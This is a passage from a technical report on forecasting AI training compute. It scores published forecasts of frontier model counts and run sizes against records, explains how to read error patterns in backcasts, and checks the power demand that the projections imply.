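For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning give a median forecast of 45 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 32 to 64. Epoch AI's list has 33, but its newest entries date from about May 2025, so it is not a year-end count. If the 24 models recorded for the end of 2024 came from an earlier version of this list, developers added nine in about half a year. Another nine in the second half would make 42, close to the median forecast, but this extrapolation does not replace a year-end count.

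Both count forecasts look high above 10^26 FLOP. The table includes Grok 4, which came out after the list's newest entries.

| Forecast | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Known models |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 3 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2026 | About 10 | 3 |

The three are Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. If that count is correct, Kumar and Manning's median was 2.3 times too high and Epoch AI's was 3.3 times too high, though Kumar and Manning's interval would just include the result. Forecasters at Epoch AI were uncertain about the count in July 2024, when their average 90th-percentile forecast for 2026 was 25 models.

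### Where undisclosed compute prevents a verdict

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. If the true figure is below 10^26, only two known models passed the threshold, and that count falls outside Kumar and Manning's interval.

The count could also be much higher. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI lists them because their performance and their developers' resources suggest that training used more than 10^25 FLOP. If all eight exceeded 10^26, there would be 11 models above that threshold, even before counting other releases from the second half of 2025. The possible range is therefore at least 2 to 11, slightly wider than the forecast interval.

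On a logarithmic scale, Kumar and Manning's interval scores 0.56 if the true count is from 3 to 11, and 4.1 if it is 2. The score can therefore differ sevenfold depending on whether one company used more or less than 10^26 FLOP to train one model.

Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Such errors partly cancel in a trend fitted to many models, but they can change the result of a comparison that depends on a few models near a threshold.

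The rule for counting models also matters. Epoch AI's forecast counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, count as one. The AI Futures Project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The three releases count as one model if this is true and as many as three if it is not, in which case some could be above 10^26 FLOP.

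Estimates of the largest run disagree even on the older models. The AI Futures Project uses GPT-4.5 as its benchmark for the largest run, but Epoch AI lists that model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of Grok-3. Either Epoch AI's estimate is far too low or the AI Futures Project did not count xAI among the leading companies. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, appears to put the compute behind GPT-4o at nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's figure. If that is right, Kumar and Manning's model starts from the wrong level in 2024, and they were wrong to forecast no models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of that year.

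The same post includes an outsider's guess that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, the highest of these estimates for a single model. Even if that guess is right, Dean's forecast of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 was about three times too high. His forecast of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 is harder to judge, because it is only about twice the estimate for Grok-3, and a company could have trained a model of that size without releasing or describing it.

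When the record is this uncertain, a modeller should score a forecast against both the lowest and highest plausible values. The forecast passes if it meets the criterion at both ends, fails if it misses at both, and is otherwise undecided. With a tolerance of a factor of 3, Dean's forecast for the world stock passes, since 18 million H100e is close to both the operating and the sold totals. His forecast of a 4 × 10^27 FLOP run fails against both Grok 4 and the guess for Mythos 5, though an undisclosed run could still change that. The forecasts of model counts above 10^26 FLOP remain undecided.

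The next comparison date is the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by then (51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). Epoch AI projects about 30 above 10^26 in its median scenario, about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive scenario. Anyone scoring these forecasts should decide beforehand how to count models with undisclosed compute and whether to count releases that share a base model.

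## What a failed backcast shows, and what a passed one leaves open

A failed backcast shows that at least one of the model, its past inputs and the historical record is wrong, but not which. The pattern of errors over time narrows down the cause. A failure does not always count against the forecast, because some of the past growth in training runs came from sources that will run out. A passed backcast can mislead if the forecast uses different settings from the test, or if developers start using their compute differently.

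### Reading the pattern of errors

| Pattern | Probable cause | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Every year except the anchor year is off by the same factor | Wrong anchor, or wrong units in a model that calculates its level from chips | Anchor the model in another year. The offset disappears from all years but the old anchor year, while an error in slope remains. |
| The error grows steadily with distance from the anchor year | Missing growth in developer share, run length or spending | Compare the growth of each factor with a separate record of that factor. |
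| The error jumps at one date and then stays about the same | A supply shock, or a change in developers' behaviour | Look for the same jump in chip sales. If they show none, compare the largest run with the developer's total research compute. |
| Total training compute matches, but the largest runs or the model counts do not | Wrong allocation among models | Enter the recorded largest-model share (LMS) and see whether the error disappears. |
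| Errors affect only a few years, or mostly small models | Missing models or bad compute estimates in the record | Score the unchanged model against another dated copy of the database, and against both ends of the uncertain estimates. |

The next table shows the errors that five faults would cause in a backcast of the largest run, anchored in 2024, if the rest of the model were correct. Errors are in OOMs, and a positive error means the backcast is too high.

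| Fault | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor three times too high | +0.48 | +0.48 | +0.48 | +0.48 | 0 |
| Growth in run length (1.4-fold a year) left out | +0.58 | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Sixfold growth in 2023 entered as 2.5-fold | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| LMS for 2022 set to 46% instead of 15% | 0 | 0 | +0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded run for 2022 three times too small | 0 | 0 | +0.48 | 0 | 0 |

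The error for 2024 is zero in every row because the model takes its level from that year. In data up to 2024, a wrong anchor therefore looks the same as a real, sudden break in the trend between 2023 and 2024. Data for 2025 can distinguish the two. If the largest run of 2025 lies on the 2020 to 2023 trend, the 2024 value was an outlier.

The last two rows are almost identical, although one reflects a fault in the allocation model and the other a fault in the record. To tell them apart, the modeller has to check more than the largest run, for instance the number of models close to it in size. Setting the LMS to 46% gives about 6 models within one OOM of the largest in 2022, but the actual number was 16. An error in the size of a single run would leave most of the other models within that range.

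In real errors, a slope can be hard to tell from a break. Recorded compute fell between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4o, and with only four or five values, a dip like that is enough to hide the difference. More often, the evidence that distinguishes them comes from a record of some other quantity.

If a backcast gets the slope wrong, records of data centre size can help explain why. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It rose from 80,000 H100e at a Google site that month to 200,000 at xAI's Colossus 1 in February 2025. If the developer's largest cluster grows at about this rate in the backcast but its training runs still grow too slowly, the model probably underestimates growth in run length. If the cluster grows too slowly, the modeller should check spending and developer share. This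 check is only approximate, because developers can spread a run over several sites or use part of one.

If a backcast fails at a break in the trend, the chip record is the first thing to check, because the failure may come from the model's assumption about chip supply. A model that assumes a constant growth rate will miss the 2023 surge in chip sales even if it describes developers' behavior perfectly.

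*Allocation Layer* (2026), a memo from an anonymous project called AI Economy Timelines, provides a short example of an allocation error. Its listed author is an "automated analysis pipeline", and it has no authority as a forecast, but it publishes its inputs. It starts from 4.0 × 10^28 FLOP of usable AI compute in 2024 and allocates 30% to training. Leading laboratories get 65% of that training compute, and the largest run gets 20% of their share. The memo then deducts 10% because chips are spread over separate clusters, which leaves 1.39 × 10^27 FLOP for the run. This is about 37 times GPT-4o, the largest 2024 release in Epoch AI's data, and nearly five times Dean's estimate for OpenAI's largest run that year.

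The total is plausible. Epoch AI's trend implies that the world had about 4 million H100e on average in 2024, which would perform roughly 4 × 10^28 FLOP that year at 30% utilisation. So the fault is in the allocation. With the other inputs unchanged, the largest run's share would have to fall from 20% to about 4% to match Dean's estimate, or to 0.5% to match GPT-4o.

The memo states that its allocation parameters "are not backcast-calibrated", but it calls the historical growth rate of 5.97-fold a year "unreproducible" from supply and reasonable allocation. Supporting that claim would require running the model over the years when that growth happened, and the memo's run starts in 2024.

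### Growth that cannot continue

Suppose a modeller forecasts the years after 2027 by assuming that chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, the quantity of chips grows 1.25-fold a year, and the leading developer's share stays constant. Dean expects 1.25-fold growth in that period, when he thinks the supply of wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips) will limit production. Under these assumptions, the largest training run grows about 1.7-fold a year. Applying that rate backwards from GPT-4o gives a 2020 run about 15 times the size of GPT-3's.

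The backcast fails badly, but the forecast could still be right. From 2020 to 2024, the largest runs grew faster than the chip stock, so they must have used a growing share of the world's compute. Developers did this by getting a larger share of the chips, using them for longer runs, or both, but neither can continue indefinitely.

Run length has a practical limit. In its projection of model counts, Epoch AI starts from runs of 100 days and estimates that developers seeking the most performance per dollar would not train for longer than about nine months. If runs kept lengthening at the past rate of 1.4-fold a year, they would reach nine months in about three years.

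The developer share has an absolute limit of one. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that together have 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. The general formula is

years until the limit = ln(limit / current share) / ln(developers' growth / world growth)

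The table applies it to other rates of world growth, with the developers' compute still growing fourfold a year from a 20% share.

| World growth per year | Years until the share is 40% | Years until the share is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 2.25 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

After that, the developers' compute can grow no faster than the world's. The timing depends heavily on supply. Slower supply growth makes the limit arrive sooner and lowers the growth rate afterwards.

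More recent figures suggest that the share is still rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a dated list of its publications, puts compute spending as of November 2026 at fourfold annual growth for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so both companies' compute grew faster than the world's even if a dollar bought no more compute than the year before.

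In practice the share will stop rising well before 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it to recommend content, place advertisements or serve cloud customers. Long-term contracts tie up much of the rest. Developers can overcome some of these obstacles by paying for access, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. But any share one developer gains comes from others, and the price of computing time rose by about 30% in early 2026.

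### Could supply accelerate?

The supply of chips may, however, grow faster once developers can no longer increase their share of it. High demand would raise prices and lead chip makers to expand, and this faster supply growth would keep the largest training runs growing at the old rate. In that case, a model that underestimates past growth would also underestimate future growth.

Supply has responded to demand before. Newly sold computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips shipped grew about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

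But that is one supplier in one quarter, and total new capacity has grown more slowly since 2023. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects growth to slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on advanced chips. This is a scenario project's forecast, so it is weaker evidence than the sales figures.

The cost of sustained acceleration is the stronger objection. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. AI chips become about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, so for the supply of compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, almost a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such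 growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Supply could therefore outpace the forecasts for a year or two and postpone the limit, but it is much less likely to replace the lost growth in developer share for the rest of the decade. A government could cause a break not found in any past trend by pooling the country's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a national US project with relative spending comparable to the Manhattan Project or Apollo could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

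Any failed backcast can be excused by saying that the past was different, so the modeller has to specify the difference and test it. For the forecast with 1.7-fold growth, the modeller should enter past supply growth, developer shares and run lengths into the same equation. If the equation then reproduces the largest runs of 2020 to 2024, the backcast failed only because it used the forecast's slower future inputs, and the remaining question is whether those inputs are right. If the equation still fails, something in its structure or its past inputs is wrong, and future limits can't explain the failure.

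### Settings that changed after the test

Kumar and Manning's model passed its retrodiction, but they changed several settings before using it to forecast.

| Setting | Retrodiction, 2020–2023 | Forecast, 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-model share | Uniform from 5% to 50%, median 28% | Lognormal between the same limits, median 16% |
| Growth in compute | Past totals, which grew 6.3-fold a year | 4.1-fold a year, with random variation |
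| Fraction of AI compute used for training | Not needed, because the database records training only | 40% in 2025 and 2026, 30% in 2027 and 2028 |
| Allocation gradient (k) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Only the allocation gradient is the same in both columns, so passing the backcast supports the way the model divides a year's compute among larger and smaller models, but not the combination of settings behind the forecast.

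Together, the changes to growth and training fraction reduce projected training compute in 2028 by a factor of about 11. Starting from the recorded total for 2023, growth of 6.3-fold a year gives 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP. Growth of 4.1-fold a year, with the training fraction falling from 40% to 30%, gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning combine the two growth rates because they trust Dean's detailed analysis more than the historical trend but don't dismiss the trend. They call the weighting subjective. To apply the 6.3 to all AI compute, they also have to assume that training's share of it was roughly constant in the past. Dean's figures would imply a training share of 20% in 2028. Kumar and Manning raise it to 30% because Dean's figure comes from a scenario of rapid AI automation. Using 20% instead would lower their estimate of total training compute in 2028 by a third.

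The new LMS distribution has a smaller effect, and the direction depends on the threshold. Compared with uniform sampling, it raises the median number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 from 68 to 81, but lowers the number above 10^28 from 4 to 3. This is because a lower LMS spreads compute over more models and makes the largest ones smaller.

The new forecasting distribution can be checked against the same test years. Kumar and Manning discard draws outside the limits, which leaves a 90% interval from about 7% to 37%. GPT-3's 46% share in 2020 is outside that interval, Gemini Ultra's 37% in 2023 is at its upper end, and only the 15% for 2022 is well inside. The distribution therefore looks too low for the test years, but it fits the provisional 2024 share of about 10% much better than the uniform distribution does.

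The lower values allow for more developers at the frontier. An LMS of 50% allows at most two runs of the largest size, while 5% allows up to 20. Kumar and Manning mention xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Since then, Epoch AI has seen signs of compute consolidating around Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI has rented out Colossus 1, although it was also planning a large expansion of its second site. If a few companies end up with most of the compute, the largest run's share could rise again.

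The forecast also applies the allocation equation further from the frontier than the retrodiction did. In 2023, the lowest threshold in the test, 10^23 FLOP, was 2.7 OOMs below Gemini Ultra. With the central settings, the largest run of 2028 is about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 is 3.3 OOMs below it. Most of the 165 models in the headline forecast would be well below the frontier, where the database has the most gaps.

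A modeller can avoid much of this uncertainty by rerunning the backcast with the forecast's own distributions. If a setting has to differ between the backcast and the forecast, the report should give both results and explain why the future value is different. Changing a setting for a good reason is better than keeping one that no longer applies, but passing the backcast with the old value does not validate the new one.

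### Changes in how developers use compute

Even with identical settings, a pass on past years is of limited use if developers start dividing their compute differently, as OpenAI did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although the exact figures are uncertain. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone to continue that pattern.

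OpenAI had not run short of compute, since Epoch AI estimates from press reports that its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Given that increase, a backcast-tested model that assigns a fixed fraction of compute to the largest run would have predicted a larger run.

The reason was a change in training methods. Developers train a language model in two stages, first pre-training on a large body of text and then post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning models" made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers use roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute without losing performance.

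In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine, with no change in the supply of chips or the developer's share. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving on pre-training as a rough figure based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

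OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not because that would have required more experiments, more training data and more time, while rivals were ahead in coding. No allocation fitted to 2020–2023 data includes these commercial pressures.

The shift may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up in eight months, after which further increases raise total training compute almost in proportion. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could maintain this pace for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Testing that forecast would require a reliable compute estimate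 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

A temporary change still matters for a forecast of a particular year. If the largest run stays the same size for two years while the world's compute triples each year, the run's share of that compute falls by a factor of nine. The largest run could then grow unusually fast for a while, because developers would have more compute relative to the size of their runs. A modeller who fits a new trend to the pause would underestimate that growth.

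The meaning of "training compute" may also change. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 20% of its compute for training runs at the end of 2027 and another 20% to generate synthetic data. The training fraction is therefore half its 2024 level if only the runs count, and unchanged if synthetic data generation counts too.

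Inference is growing too, which may affect how supply should be measured. Epoch AI finds that capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of inference capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. An H100e based on operations per second is therefore an increasingly poor measure of a chip's value for inference. If manufacturers design more chips specifically for inference, a model that lets H100e move freely between inference and training could overstate the compute available for large runs.

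One response is to backcast a broader quantity. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct the company's combined compute for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. The series is close to exponential, although they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, their price and their utilisation. Shifting compute from training runs to experiments doesn't change this total, so it is a steadier target than the compute used in the largest run.

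It does not remove the allocation problem for anyone who needs to know the size of a training run. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experimental compute stay proportional to total compute. GPT-5 shows a flagship model's training compute can fall while total compute rises.

### Checking the implied power demand

A backcast tests a forecast against past years only, so it cannot detect that the forecast needs more electricity in 2030 than anyone expects to supply. Epoch AI used a separate check for this in its projection of model counts:

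1. Add up the training compute of all the models forecast for a year.
2. Divide it by the number of seconds in a year and by the performance that the best available chip achieves in practice. This gives the number of chips needed.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the power each one draws.
4. Compare the result with separate estimates of the power available for AI.

The modeller can use the same method to find the total cost by multiplying by the price of a chip instead. The check covers all training runs together, which matters because the scenario inputs set a value only for the largest run.

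For 2030, the first versions of two scenarios failed, and Epoch AI reduced the investment in the largest cluster.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030, first version | Largest cluster in 2030, final version | Power for all training runs, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $300 billion | $200 billion | 50 GW |
| Aggressive | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 700 GW |

If power demand is proportional to investment, the original median scenario would have needed about 75 GW, and the other original scenario about 1,400 GW. Epoch AI expected AI data centres worldwide to have on the order of 100 GW in 2030, so the median scenario would have left only about a quarter of that for inference, experiments and everything else.

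No backcast could have found this, because both versions of the median scenario start from a $3 billion cluster at the beginning of 2025 and differ only in future years. Epoch AI's backtest also left out investment.

The cut also shows how far a trend can exceed what is feasible. Continuing the past compute trend requires investment to grow 3.1-fold a year, which turns $3 billion into about $280 billion in four years and $860 billion in five. Reaching $200 billion after five years takes growth of only 2.3-fold a year. With Epoch AI's rates for hardware and run length, the largest run would then grow about 3.4-fold a year, well below the 4.6-fold trend that the median scenario is supposed to continue. The scenario can match both the trend and the $200 billion figure only if the cluster reaches that amount a little under four years after the start.

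Other evidence supports the revised median figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends past trends in the largest computing clusters and projects that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. By comparison, the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known, has about 1.1 GW.

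Scaling up the 9 GW gives a rough total to compare with Epoch AI's. By 2030, the median run lasts about half a year. If all training runs together need five times the compute of the largest, as in the median scenario, they need about 23 GW if developers keep their clusters busy all year, or 45 GW if the clusters stand idle between runs. Epoch AI's total of 50 GW is above both estimates, but within about a factor of two of them.

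The aggressive scenario is harder to defend. It passes only if nearly all the power in a very high forecast goes to training. Epoch AI takes its upper bound of about 700 GW from a RAND report, but elsewhere describes that report's forecasts as ranging from 45 to 327 GW. The scenario fails against 327 GW, even after the cut. Epoch AI calls the scenario plausible but unlikely.

Dean's forecast can be checked the same way. His figures imply 9 GW for AI data centres in 2024, close to the industry estimate of 11 GW that Epoch AI cites. For the end of 2027, they imply about 60 GW worldwide and 10 GW for the leading company, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. The forecast passes the check through 2027. But Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate reached 435 GW by 2030, more than four times the 100 GW that Epoch AI expected.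 Europe 2031 assumes slower growth.

Power demand also gives a reason for Kumar and Manning's change of growth rate, which their retrodiction could not justify. The historical 6.3-fold growth fits the test years, but continuing it to 2028 would require about 78 GW for training released models, at 30% utilisation and Dean's 2027 figure of 550 watts per H100e. That is more than Dean forecasts for all AI worldwide at the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning's central forecast needs about 7 GW and passes this check, but it uses a lower growth rate that the retrodiction did not test.

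Checking a forecast against future power supply is uncertain because estimates of that supply vary widely, and developers who expect high returns can build faster than forecasters assume. The check can cast doubt on a forecast that needs too much power, but it can't detect one that is far too low.
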